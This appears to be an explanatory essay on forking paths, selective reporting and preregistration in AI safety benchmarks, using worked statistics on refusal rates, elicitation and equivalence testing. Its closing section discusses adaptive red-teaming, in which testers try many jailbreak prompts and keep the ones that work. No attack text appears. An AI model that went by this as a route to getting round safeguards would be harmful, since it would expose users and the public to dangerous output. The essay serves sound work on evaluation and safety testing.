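# Forking paths in AI safety evaluation: can preregistration curb selective reporting?

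## How a safety score is made, and what forking paths and preregistration are

AI developers test their models for dangerous or unwanted behavior before release and publish many of the results. Much of this testing relies on safety benchmarks. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, meant to measure one safety-relevant property of a model, such as bias, refusal of harmful requests or the ability to help with a cyberattack. The result is usually a single number, which the developer publishes in the model's system card, a document reporting its tests of the model at release.

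A safety score reflects both the model and the many decisions made by the people who ran the test. Many of those decisions could defensibly have gone another way, and evaluators often make them after seeing some of the results. Gelman and Loken's *The garden of forking paths* (2013) named this situation after a story by Jorge Luis Borges. Medicine and psychology address the same problem with preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan of their hypotheses, methods and analysis before the data exist, or at least before they have seen them. Whether preregistration suits AI testing depends on what the decisions are, which is easiest to see by following one score from the first question to the published number.

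### From a question to a published figure

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new assistant refuses harmful requests. Its staff write a benchmark of 600 harmful requests, on subjects from weapons to fraud, and 400 harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a Linux computer. The team must make about a dozen decisions before it can put a percentage in the system card.

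Evaluators first choose a model version. One product name can cover several versions, and the company that hosts a model may compress it or limit how much text it can take in. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore recommends that evaluators record which provider served the model. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Evaluators next decide whether to send each request alone or to put in front of it the standing instructions that real users' conversations carry. They then choose how much reasoning the model may do before it answers, and the sampling settings, chiefly the "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into the model's wording. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all variation in the output, because the way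 a provider batches requests also affects it.

The team must also choose a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up tasks or combines several calls to the model. For a refusal test, the team might use no scaffold, or it might send the requests through the agent product that customers buy. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

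Answer format and parsing can change a model's score. The model can reply freely or pick from fixed options, and a program called the parser turns the reply into a label that a computer can count. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) gives an example from a set of science questions. The default scorer read only the first character of each reply. When the prompt asked models to reason before answering, their replies began with words like "Let" or "First", and the scorer marked them wrong whatever they concluded. Either of two repairs left fewer than 3% of the previously correct answers wrong.

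Evaluators usually score free text with a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. They have to write its instructions and decide, for example, whether a reply counts as a refusal if it declines and then explains some general chemistry.

The team must next decide which responses to exclude. Suppose the assistant refuses 540 of the 600 harmful requests, complies with 30, and gives no usable response to the other 30 because of timeouts and filters. The refusal rate is 90% if the team counts the unusable responses as failures to refuse, 94.7% if it drops them, and 95% if it counts them as refusals. Independent testers faced a similar choice in June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards route some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis kept the older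 model's answers in the score, while another, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure.

Four choices remain, and all of them concern the summary.

- The metric could be the share of harmful requests refused, the share of harmless ones wrongly refused, or the severity of the worst answer. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 covers both the first and the second.
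- The subset could be every item, or only those in English, or only those that take a single exchange.
- Aggregation matters once the team puts each request to the model several times. Anthropic's guide works through the arithmetic for a model that succeeds on 75% of attempts: it succeeds on all three of three attempts about 42% of the time. It succeeds on at least one of the three about 98% of the time.
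- The comparison model decides how the number reads. A refusal rate of 94% is progress beside a predecessor at 91% and a lapse beside a competitor at 97%.

A specification is one complete set of such choices. If each of the twelve steps had only two defensible options, the benchmark would have 4,096 specifications, but a system card reports results for only one or a few. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) catalogs about thirty choices of this kind in behavioral experiments on AI models. Vaccaro thinks conventional machine-learning benchmarks leave less room for such choices because their test items and metrics are standard. That is fair for a multiple-choice exam, but a refusal test with a custom prompt, a scaffold and a judge model has much more of the flexibility that worries Vaccaro, and trying another configuration is easy. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026)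 and similar studies investigate experimentally how much each choice changes a real safety score.

### The development loop

A competent team runs a new benchmark more than once before reporting a result. It runs a small batch, inspects the transcripts (the full records of what the model received and produced), fixes any problems with the test or the model, and runs the test again. It repeats these steps until the results look trustworthy, and then writes the system card.

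Most of this is good practice, because a broken test measures nothing and often the only way to find the fault is to look at results. Anthropic's guide warns that when a frontier model fails a task on all of many attempts, the task is usually faulty. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found faults of this kind. A task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the checks accepted it in only one place. The UK's AI Security Institute read its own transcripts and found that two agents were calling a tool in fewer than half of their turns, though their instructions required a call every turn, so a score from those runs would partly have measured how well the agents followed the scaffold's instructions.

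Tests of dangerous capability also need iteration because they aim to find out what a model can do, and a team that never changed its first prompt would often underestimate the model. Evaluators have to try to bring out its abilities through prompting, tools or further training, which is called elicitation. The International Network therefore treats repeated adjustment as normal work and asks evaluators to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

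The purpose of safety testing is to repair the model, but repairs can change what a score describes. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had regressed in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the standing instructions on its own website had largely dealt with this and with weaknesses in child safety. The improved behavior therefore belongs to the model plus those instructions. Changing a test also affects what its scores mean. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic sensibly updated its multi-turn tests to keep up with new kinds of attack, but the new scores are comparable with an older model's only if the older model is run on the new tests too.

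If a team looks for faults in its evaluation after a disappointing score but stops when it gets a pleasing one, the final score will be biased in that direction, even if every repair is correct.

### Four ways to arrive at one result

Gelman and Loken's notation makes this precise. Let *y* be the data and *T* the test that a researcher computes from them. The Greek letter *φ* stands for all the choices that turn raw data into a test: what to exclude, how to code the answers, which comparison to make. In a safety evaluation, *y* is the collection of recorded answers, *φ* is the specification, and *T(y;φ)* is the resulting figure or comparison between models. (An AI evaluator's *φ* also reaches back to the prompt and the settings, because it is cheap to change them and collect new answers.)

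| Procedure | Notation | In a safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | T(y) | The benchmark allows one way to run and score it, and the team uses that |
| Preregistered choice | T(y;φ) | The team picks one specification among many, records it, and then runs the model |
| One test, dependent on the data | T(y;φ(y)) | The team sees the answers, settles on the scoring that seems right for them and computes one figure; other answers would have led it to score differently |
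| Fishing | T(y;φ_best(y)) | The team computes the figure under J specifications, φ_1 to φ_J, and reports the best |

Gelman and Loken think researchers usually run only one test, but choose it based on the data. When critics point this out, the researchers think they are being accused of fishing, which means running many tests and reporting the best result. They truthfully deny it, as if that showed they had planned the whole analysis in advance.

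Suppose that on the first run of the invented benchmark, the new assistant refuses 91% of harmful requests and its predecessor refuses 94%. This surprises the team, so they read the transcripts and find that the judge has been wrongly failing answers in which the assistant declines and then offers a crisis line. They correct the judge's instructions, rescore both models, and get 96% for the new assistant and 95% for its predecessor. They applied the correction evenly and reported only one comparison. But if the first run had given 96% and 94%, nobody would have read the transcripts, and the old instructions would have stayed in place. The scoring rule was therefore a function of the data, *φ(y)*, even though no one did anything dishonest.

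Gelman and Loken take their examples from psychology. Two studies published in the same journal in 2013 examined how women's behavior varies over the menstrual cycle. Beall and Tracy, who studied the wearing of red and pink, compared days 6 to 14 with all other days. Durante and colleagues, who studied voting intentions, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Each team found a statistically significant result with its own rule, and either rule could pass for standard practice. Gelman and Loken accept that Beall and Tracy were not fishing for a significant result. They object that, with other data, the same researchers might have chosen the other rule and thought it the obvious one. In a later exchange, Gelman (2018) called this "multiple potential testing" in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, and added that choices in cleaning the data create forks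 just as choices of analysis do.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if no real effect exists. It therefore depends on data that might have turned up, and on how the researchers would have analyzed them. Gelman and Loken grant that it is somewhat paradoxical to fault a study for what its researchers would have done with data they never had, but reply that this comes with using a p-value. Safety scores often come without a p-value, but an error bar around a refusal rate similarly assumes that the team would have scored any other set of answers in the same way.

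Safety evaluation differs from psychology in two ways that affect how much of the argument carries over. First, Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity would matter little with large real effects, large samples and small measurement error, and a benchmark with thousands of items does have a large sample. This reduces the chance variation that someone fishing for a result can exploit, but it doesn't reduce the shift in scores that comes from rewriting a judge's instructions. Second, a psychologist usually hopes to find an effect, whereas a developer testing for dangerous capability may well hope to find none. The favorable choice is then the one that leads to a low score, and a halfhearted attempt to elicit the capability is enough to produce one.

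### How much flexibility can inflate

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used the phrase "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions researchers can make when collecting and analyzing data, such as when to stop collecting and which observations to drop. To measure the problem, they simulated experiments in which no effect existed, using 15,000 random samples that each started with two groups of 20 observations. By the usual standard, 5% of such experiments should give a false positive. The simulated researcher had some freedom in these decisions and took any significant result that appeared.

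| Freedom the researcher uses | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| (A) Two related outcome measures, tested separately and as an average | 9.5% |
| (B) Ten more observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| (C) Option to control for gender or its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| (D) Three conditions, with the option to drop one | 12.6% |
| A and B together | 14.4% |
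| A, B and C together | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Each of these has a counterpart in AI testing. A team can score refusals by rate or by severity, sample more answers after an unwelcome result, adjust for the topic of the request, or drop one of three prompts.

To show that this works with real people, Simmons and colleagues also ran an experiment that reached an impossible conclusion. In the short version of their report, 20 undergraduates heard either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song, and those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth (p = .040). In the full version, the researchers tested 34 students, played a third song, asked a dozen or so other questions, and checked the results after roughly every ten participants. The effect also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father; without the adjustment, p was .33.

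The 60.7% is the false-positive rate for a researcher who tries every one of the options on small samples of pure noise and always reports the significant one. It shows how much four ordinary liberties can raise the error rate when combined, but it does not estimate how many published findings, or safety scores, are wrong. Simmons and colleagues blamed ambiguity about the right analysis combined with the wish for a result, rather than malice. That combination lets people persuade themselves that the convenient choice was the correct one.

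### Forking paths, searching and selective reporting

Writers often run three problems together under the label "p-hacking", and a remedy for one may leave the others untouched.

Forking paths are present when the choice of analysis depends on the data seen, even if the team runs only one analysis. Deliberate searching means trying many specifications to find a favorable one. Selective reporting means publishing some results and leaving out others because of what they show. Fishing, in Gelman and Loken's sense, combines a search with selective reporting, since the team doesn't publish the results of the losing specifications. A team that searched just as widely but published every result would not mislead readers. Selective reporting can also happen when the analysis has no flexibility. For example, a developer might run five benchmarks, each under a specification fixed in advance, and publish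 only the four that came out well.

An analysis plan fixes the choices within a single study, but it cannot reveal a benchmark that the developer ran and never mentioned. Detecting that requires a list of every evaluation begun. Simmons and colleagues, who proposed disclosure rules for authors and reviewers, similarly admitted that their rules could not uncover experiments that researchers never reported.

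### What preregistration commits a team to

Nosek and colleagues (2018), in *The preregistration revolution*, define preregistration as setting out research questions and an analysis plan before observing the outcomes. Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, objects that this conflates two commitments. Registering a prediction makes clear where a hypothesis came from, while registering an analysis plan limits the ways a researcher can produce evidence for it. The plan matters more for safety scores, because a developer often has no theory to test and only wants a trustworthy number. Some worry that preregistration suits only significance tests, but Vaccaro argues that a team can just as well register a metric, a threshold or a set of held-out items.

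An analysis plan fixes the outcomes, exclusions, statistical tests and decision rules. For the invented benchmark, it might set the refusal rate on the 600 harmful requests as the main outcome, count blanks as failures, and specify the judge's version and exact instructions. It might also allow the developer to claim an improvement only if the 95% interval for the difference between the two models lies above zero. A plan can also include rules for fixing problems. Vaccaro's template for AI experiments lets researchers register conditional rules, such as switching to harder items if accuracy in a pilot run exceeds 90%. The team with the faulty judge could similarly have committed to checking 100 transcripts from each model, whatever the first score was.

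Definitions of preregistration differ on who must be able to see the plan. Vaccaro uses the term for a public commitment. The International Network's glossary calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations, and describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before starting to bring in the model. An evaluator could do all of that privately. This might discipline the team just as much, but outsiders could not compare the plan with the published result.

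A registered report goes further than a deposited plan. Researchers submit the plan to a journal, which reviews it and accepts the paper in principle before any results exist, so the decision to publish cannot depend on them.

Unexpected events can disrupt a study's plan, such as a provider withdrawing a model version halfway through the test. Any departure from the registered plan is called a deviation, and deviations are acceptable if the team discloses them. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), a protocol for a survey experiment on AI in surgery, specifies a table that will list, for each deviation, the registered decision, the change, the reason, and the result the original analysis would have given.

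In a confirmatory analysis, researchers test a claim using a method they fixed in advance. In an exploratory analysis, they choose the method in response to the data, looking for claims worth testing. They cannot use the same data both to find a claim and to test it. Gelman and Loken cite the psychologists Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who found a large and significant link between political attitudes and a perceptual judgment. Before publishing, the team collected a new sample under a fixed protocol, with a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and found no significant effect (p = .59).

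Gelman and Loken recommend this two-step design where new data are easy to get, as they usually are with a language model. They are less enthusiastic about preregistration in general, and say it hardly seems possible for most of their own projects, where the best hypotheses came from looking at the data. Safety teams can say much the same about their prompts and judges. Vaccaro addresses this by leaving researchers free to explore and asking them, in the template, to report how many prompts they tried, which models they tested along the way, and whether early results shaped their final hypotheses. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts before registering one has not necessarily misbehaved, but may have picked the prompt that gave the expected answer.

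## What statistical theory says about selection and about binding plans

The advantage a researcher gains by trying fifteen prompts and then registering the most convenient one can be calculated with probability theory. The simplest case is a series of independent significance tests at the 5% level. If no real effect exists, one test is correctly negative 95% of the time, and *k* tests are all negative with probability 0.95^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% for ten tests.

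A reader who sees only the published test cannot know whether others were run. Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, distinguishes a "computed" error rate, which counts only the tests in the report, from an "actual" one, which also counts the tests left out. If a researcher runs three independent tests and publishes the only significant one, the computed rate is 5% and the actual rate is 14%. Overlapping tests, such as those on two related outcome measures and their average in the simulations by Simmons and colleagues, inflate the rate less than independent ones.

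### The lowest of ten runs

System cards mostly report percentages, and choosing among runs shifts a percentage too. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 10% of all requests of some kind, and a benchmark samples 200 requests of that kind. The standard error, which is the typical distance between one run's score and the true rate, is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.12 percentage points. A team runs the benchmark ten times, each time with a new sample and a different prompt. The prompts happen to be equally good, so the scores differ only by chance, and the team publishes the lowest one.

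If the scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of *k* runs lies on average *e_k* standard errors below the true rate, where

e_k = k ∫ z f(z) F(z)^(k−1) dz

and *f* and *F* are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. (The integral averages the distance *z* over all the ways in which one run can lie that far out while the other *k* − 1 lie less far out in the same direction.) For ten runs *e_k* is 1.54. The expected published score is then 10 − 1.54 × 2.12, or about 6.7%, for a model that is no safer than before.

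| Runs tried | Chance of a false positive in that many independent tests | Expected shift of the lowest score, in standard errors | Expected lowest score with 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 10.0% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.85 | 8.2% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 | 6.0% |
| 100 | 99% | 2.51 | 4.7% |

Most of the distortion comes from the first ten runs, which lower the score by 3.3 points. The next ninety lower it by only another two.

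In practice, teams usually run every prompt on the same items, which reduces the problem. If the sample happens to contain easy requests, all ten runs benefit equally, so choosing among them gains nothing from that luck. If the correlation between runs is *ρ*, the runs share a fraction *ρ* of their error variance. Selection affects only the remaining 1 − *ρ*, so the expected shift becomes 1.54 × 2.12 × √(1 − *ρ*). With a correlation of 0.75, the shift halves and the expected lowest score is 8.4%. A bigger benchmark also helps. With 2,000 requests and independent runs, the standard error falls to 0.67 points and the expected lowest of the ten scores is about 9.0%.

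### Specifications that truly differ

The calculation changes if the ten specifications have different true rates. Suppose these rates average 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest true rate then lies about 1.54 × 3, or 4.6 points, below the average. The number of requests doesn't affect this gap, because the team is choosing among specifications that really differ.

A finite benchmark has both sources of variation, and their variances add. For 200 requests, the combined standard deviation is √(3² + 2.12²), or 3.67 points, so the expected lowest score is 4.3%.

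| Requests per run | Chance only, independent runs | Chance only, correlation 0.75 | True differences of 3 points, plus independent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.7% | 8.4% | 4.3% |
| 2,000 | 9.0% | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| 20,000 | 9.7% | 9.8% | 5.4% |

The first two columns of scores approach the true 10% as the benchmark grows, but the last column levels off at 5.4%. A large benchmark therefore protects against selection among scores that differ only by noise, but not against selection among prompts, judges or scaffolds that measure somewhat different things.

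Vaccaro ran language models through 2,430 specifications of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift toward a number mentioned beforehand. The specifications varied the model family, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers, among other choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

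Error bars on one run do not show the effect of choosing among specifications. A score of 5.3% on 2,000 requests has a 95% interval of about 4.3% to 6.3%, which is roughly right for that one specification. But the interval does not cover the other nine specifications, whose average is nearly twice as high, and a larger benchmark would only narrow it around the flattering score. When specifications truly differ, there may be no single true rate. A reader who wants to know how the model behaves for ordinary users has to know which specification resembles ordinary use, and a team that chose its specification by the score has not established that.

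A rerun on new requests separates the two effects. In the mixed case with 200 requests, the winning specification scores 4.3% but has an expected true rate of 6.2%, so its score on a fresh sample would rise to about 6.2%. The remaining gap between 6.2% and 10% would persist however many times the same specification was replicated.

### Claims that a model is not dangerous

A developer that hopes to find no dangerous capability wants a null result. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* discusses "null-hacking" among academic researchers, who use their freedom to obtain insignificant results. It cites evidence that economists report selectively in favor of "no effect" conclusions. Null-hacking a safety test takes little skill, because a small sample or weak elicitation makes a null result more likely.

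A developer might compare a new model with its predecessor on 200 requests each. If the old model responds harmfully to 10% of them and the new one has a true rate of 15%, an ordinary significance test will detect the increase only about a third of the time. Otherwise, the developer can truthfully report that it found no significant difference. Zero successes in 20 attempts at a dangerous task can be equally weak evidence of safety, because that result is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate of almost 14%.

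Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that there is no meaningful difference. The evaluator names a margin, the largest difference too small to matter, and takes as the null hypothesis that the true difference is at least that big. To claim equivalence, the evaluator has to reject both a rise beyond the margin and a fall beyond it, each with a one-sided test at 5%. Both are rejected when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies wholly inside the margin. Safety testers often care only about a rise, and then they need only the first of these tests, called a non-inferiority test.

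If the margin is 5 points and both models have a true rate of 10%, the standard error of the difference is 3 points with 200 requests per model. The new model then passes only about half the time, although it is no worse than the old one. With 2,000 requests per model, it passes almost always. Unlike the ordinary test, this one makes it harder for a developer to claim safety from a small sample.

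A team must set the margin before it sees the results, and should base it on an argument about harm. Otherwise, a team whose interval reaches 7.1 points can decide afterwards that 8 points is a sensible margin. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, comes close to requiring this. At a minimum, a developer that concludes its model is below a risk threshold must state which results would have shown the opposite. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, in public or with a credible third party.

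Equivalence testing cannot make up for weak elicitation. Suppose a competent prompt would show rates of 10% for the old model and 16% for the new one, a rise beyond the 5-point margin. If the evaluators' prompt brings out only half of the behavior, they will measure about 5% and 8%, and with 2,000 requests the new model will comfortably pass the test. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so a plan that fixes the margin must also fix the elicitation effort.

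Preregistration also doesn't make it easier to establish that a model cannot do X, because that claim covers every setting. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) raises this problem for claims about techniques, in a dialogue between two invented philosophers. Socart, the skeptic, observes that a claim that a technique helps needs only one setting in which it does, while a claim that it doesn't help covers every setting. Zeny, who favors preregistration, concedes that a plan doesn't make the negative claim easier to establish. A plan can support at most the narrower claim that a stated amount and kind of effort did not bring X out.

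### When a plan binds

A plan removes the selection computed above only under four conditions:

- The team writes the plan before anyone looks at the data.
- The plan fixes one specification, or a stated set of specifications whose results the team will publish in full.
- The team reports every study it registers.
- Someone compares the plan with the report.

All four are harder to meet when a team can run a model privately in minutes.

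A psychologist who registers a plan in March and recruits students in April could not have seen the results in March. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, argue that preregistration's protection comes from this fact and disappears with language models. Once a company has released a model, a researcher can run the whole study, adjust the prompt until the answer looks right, register that version and run it again. The plan is then correctly dated but offers very little protection. In human research, recruiting and paying participants and getting ethical approval slow such a search down, as Vaccaro notes, whereas another configuration of an AI experiment takes seconds and costs cents. Søgaard and colleagues point out that a clinical trial has an obvious deadline for registration, before the first patient receives treatment,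 but they can find no equivalent in language research.

To ensure that the confirmatory data do not exist at registration, Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers settle the procedure on current models and register it with a list of eligible models that do not exist yet. The confirmatory run then uses the first eligible model to appear. The eligibility criteria, such as a price limit or a maximum rate of unusable answers, must be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies. This works for questions about language models in general. A safety evaluator usually asks about one particular model, but the same idea applies if the developer registers before the final version finishes training, or an outside tester does so before receiving access.

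Maziarz adopts an ideal from Wicherts and colleagues, that a plan should specify every step, allow only one reading of each, and rule out any further steps. Few plans come close, and sensible researchers often write conditional rules instead, such as dropping an item if it proves unreliable. Rubin (2017), in *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*, objects that registering a fork does not remove it. Three conditional rules create eight possible tests, which in Rubin's calculation raise the error rate from 5% to 33.66% over a long series of replications. Rubin would either halve the significance threshold for each fork or give up this way of reasoning about error rates.

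The 33.66% chance that at least one of eight independent tests gives a false positive is better read as a ceiling on the procedure's error rate, because the researcher runs only one of the eight in any one replication. If something unrelated to the outcome decides which one, and each test keeps its 5% error rate where it is used, the overall error rate is also 5%. It approaches the ceiling only as the rule for choosing a test becomes more likely to pick a significant one. Switching to harder items after a pilot on separate items should therefore raise the error rate little, whereas revising the judge's instructions whenever the refusal rate is disappointing can raise it much more. A team can also simulate its rules on artificial data with no effect, count the false positives and adjust the threshold if necessary, but only if it has written the rules down.

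Unforeseen changes are more troublesome. Rubin (2024) argues that if researchers treat a plan as "a plan, not a prison", the number of possible tests is unknown, and so is the error rate, even in a study where nothing goes wrong. In the figures Rubin collects from five fields, about three quarters of registered studies departed from their plans at least once. Rubin accepts that a fixed plan helps where people understand their procedure well, as in industrial quality control, where testers know the smallest effect that matters and the costs of each kind of mistake. A developer that runs the same refusal test on successive releases is in roughly that position, but one building its first test of a new capability is much closer to a scientist who does not yet have that knowledge.

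Teams can reduce the problem by reporting the planned result beside the revised one, as the protocol for the surgery survey requires. The planned result keeps its original error rate whatever else the team computes, provided the planned analysis is still valid. If a broken judge has made that analysis invalid, readers can at least see how much the repair changed the score.

A lab that registers ten plans privately, runs all ten and publishes only the best result reproduces the selection bias shown in the table of the lowest of ten runs. With a language model, this takes an afternoon. Registries do not necessarily prevent it. *The paper is the preregistration of the replication* quotes AsPredicted, a popular registration service, which explains that forcing all plans to become public eventually would make registering less attractive, so researchers would register fewer studies. Letting plans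 stay private is a reasonable trade for a voluntary service among academics, but it gives a developer with a commercial interest in the result the easiest way around preregistration, which is to register many plans and publish only the best result.

A preregistered plan that nobody reads can lend a paper credibility without constraining its analysis. The blog post *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023) discusses a paper on replicability whose critics went looking for the plan. They found one document describing an analysis that had ended up in the appendix and another describing exploratory analyses that were not in the paper. When they asked the research team whether the main analysis matched any registration, the team could not yet tell them. Comparing a plan with a paper can reveal a mismatch, but it cannot reveal runs that happened before the plan was written. An auditor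 needs the usage logs to find those runs, and only the developer has the logs for an unreleased model.

### Does it matter when someone thought of the analysis?

Some philosophers and psychologists doubt the premise behind all this. Their objections bear on safety evaluation to very different degrees.

The defense of registration rests on an idea that the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severity. A claim has passed a severe test if the method would very probably have given a worse result had the claim been false. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, uses severity to explain why selection usually weakens evidence but sometimes does not. Suppose the police search an entire DNA database for a match with a sample from a crime scene. They have considered a huge number of hypotheses and picked the one that fits, but the match is still good evidence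 because a false match is so improbable. The size of the database still matters. With a million profiles and a false-match rate of one in a billion, the chance of any false match is about 0.1%, but at a rate of one in a hundred thousand the police should expect ten false matches. Mayo's concern is the probability of error in the whole procedure, and a plan is useful because it lets others judge that probability.

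Rubin replies that this is only one notion of severity. For Karl Popper, whom advocates of registration often cite, a test is severe if the evidence *e* is much more probable given the hypothesis *h* and background knowledge *b* than given *b* alone, that is, if p(e | h, b) / p(e | b) is large. This ratio has no term for how the researcher privately arrived at *e*. Popper expected scientists to be biased toward their own theories and relied on rivals to criticize those theories in public. Some Bayesian statisticians reach a similar position for a different reason. They hold that the data carry the same weight whether or not the researcher had planned when to stop collecting them.

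Neither argument makes a selected safety score reliable. The 6.7% in the worked example is too low whether or not anyone computes a p-value, and a Bayesian who sees that score without knowing about the nine higher ones will also believe the model is safer than it is. To draw the right conclusion, the Bayesian needs to see all ten scores or know that this one was the lowest. Popper's remedy requires rivals who can attack the claim, and a developer's rivals generally lack the means to do so before release.

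The most practical objection to preregistration also depends on access. Rubin (2020), in *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?*, argues that readers do not need to know what researchers planned if the researchers are open about what they did. They should give clear reasons for the current hypotheses and methods, publish the data, materials and code, and show that the conclusion survives other reasonable analyses. This argument is strong for an evaluation of a public model with public test items, where such openness is probably more useful than a plan. Anyone can rerun the test with another judge or prompt, and a specification curve would show the spread of results directly. But evaluations are often less open than this. Developers have good reasons to withhold test items about weapons, and commercial reasons to withhold much else. Data released from the published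 run also do not show the runs that the team discarded.

Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that the debate focuses on the wrong weakness. A statistical test is informative to the extent that the statistical model matches the theory it is supposed to test, and registration does nothing to improve a poor match. Two of them, Donkin and Szollosi, defend this view in a blog post, *Unpacking the Disagreement*, with the example of a correlation between two columns of an unlabeled data set. However solid the statistics, nobody could say whether the correlation would recur without knowing what population the numbers came from. They grant that a plan guards against one kind of bias, in how a researcher interprets a statistic, but the same researcher also chose the question and designed the study.

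This is a serious criticism of safety benchmarks. If a model refuses 96% of 600 written requests, a developer can't infer how it will respond to real users next month without an account of how those requests represent real ones. A developer can also register a meaningless benchmark and follow the plan exactly. But the criticism is no reason to allow selective reporting of a meaningful benchmark. BETA, the Australian government's behavioral economics team, suggests in reply that the case for registration may be stronger for evaluations of whether a policy achieves its aim than for tests of a scientific theory. A release test is closer to a policy evaluation, since the developer wants to know whether a product meets a standard. BETA also accepts that such work is only as good as the theory behind it.

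### Searching before registering

Maziarz's objection applies even to a perfect plan. In many fields, small and defensible changes in design alter the results, and experienced researchers have a sense of which design will give which result. They can therefore register a favorable design in good faith and follow it exactly, without any secret trial runs. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking". A drug company may register a trial that admits only the patients most likely to benefit, or one that compares an old antihistamine with a sugar pill rather than with a placebo that imitates the drug's side effects, which would make the drug look weaker. As teams that want novel results register designs that differ from the published ones, the literature fills up with well-conducted studies that contradict each other.

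AI developers can test designs on the previous model instead of relying on intuition. Suppose a team tries ten specifications on the old model, whose true rates again differ by a standard deviation of 3 points, and registers the most favorable one for the new model. The share of the 4.6-point advantage that carries over depends on how similarly the two models react to the specifications. If the true rates correlate at 0.8 across the two models, about 3.7 points carry over to the registered and apparently confirmatory result, compared with only about 1.4 points at a correlation of 0.3. The protocol of Thomas and colleagues relies on a low correlation, since a configuration that pushes one model toward the desired answer frequently fails on the next. The correlation may well be higher between successive versions of one company's model.

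A plan by itself cannot stop this, but an outsider can by choosing the specification or asking for a set of them. Disclosing the pilot runs would at least show how wide the search was. Maziarz's suggestions include analyzing data under many defensible specifications at once, which addresses the fragility directly.

Søgaard and colleagues have Socart argue that registration can harm honest researchers, because people who have publicly made a prediction become invested in it and may defend it harder when the first results are bad. Registration might also push a young field toward safe questions and away from open-ended study of what a model does. Zeny answers that exploratory work would not need a plan as long as it was labeled as exploratory. Their compromise is to require registration only where little error can be tolerated. They contrast a researcher who builds a hate-speech detector for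 a social media company with a colleague who sorts the company's posts by topic, and would rather see caution from the first. In 2023 they considered most language research harmless, with mistakes that others could quickly correct. Tests that inform the release of a model with dangerous capabilities clearly leave little room for error, so the compromise would require registering them.

### When the aim is to find the worst case

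The hardest objection to preregistration comes from safety testing itself. Attackers try many prompts, keep the ones that work and adapt to the defenses they meet. A test that fixes one prompt in advance will therefore understate what a determined person can get out of the model, and the result is useless if the tester sticks with a failing attack just to follow the plan. On this view, safety testing has to be adaptive, and preregistration would make it worse.

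The objection is correct about fixing the prompt. Whether selection is a mistake depends on the quantity the evaluator wants to estimate. If the claim is about ordinary use, that quantity is something like an average, and reporting the most extreme of ten prompts distorts it. If the claim is about the worst that an attacker with certain resources could achieve, the quantity is a maximum, and trying many prompts and choosing the strongest is the right way to estimate it. Choosing the weakest prompt would underestimate both the average and the maximum.

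Some results of such a search need no statistical correction. If a tester extracts a recipe for a toxin on the four-thousandth attempt, and a chemist confirms that it works, then the model can produce the recipe. As in Mayo's example of the DNA match, a wide search does no harm when a false hit is nearly impossible. But the tester cannot tell from that one success how often the attack works.

The measured success rate of the best-looking prompt needs a correction, because part of its lead is luck. Suppose a team tests ten attack prompts, each on a separate set of 200 requests, and the prompts' true success rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The winner will show a rate of about 15.7% on average, but its expected true rate is 13.8%. If the team then runs the winning prompt once on 2,000 new requests, it gets an unbiased estimate of that prompt's rate, with a margin of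 error of about 1.5 points, however freely it searched beforehand.

In a plan for this kind of test, the team would register how it will search for attacks without fixing the prompts in advance. It would specify who or what generates the attacks, what the attackers may learn from each failure, how many attempts, hours or dollars they have, and when they stop. It would also specify how it will choose the winning attack and which fresh items it will use for the final measurement. The testers can adapt freely within those limits.

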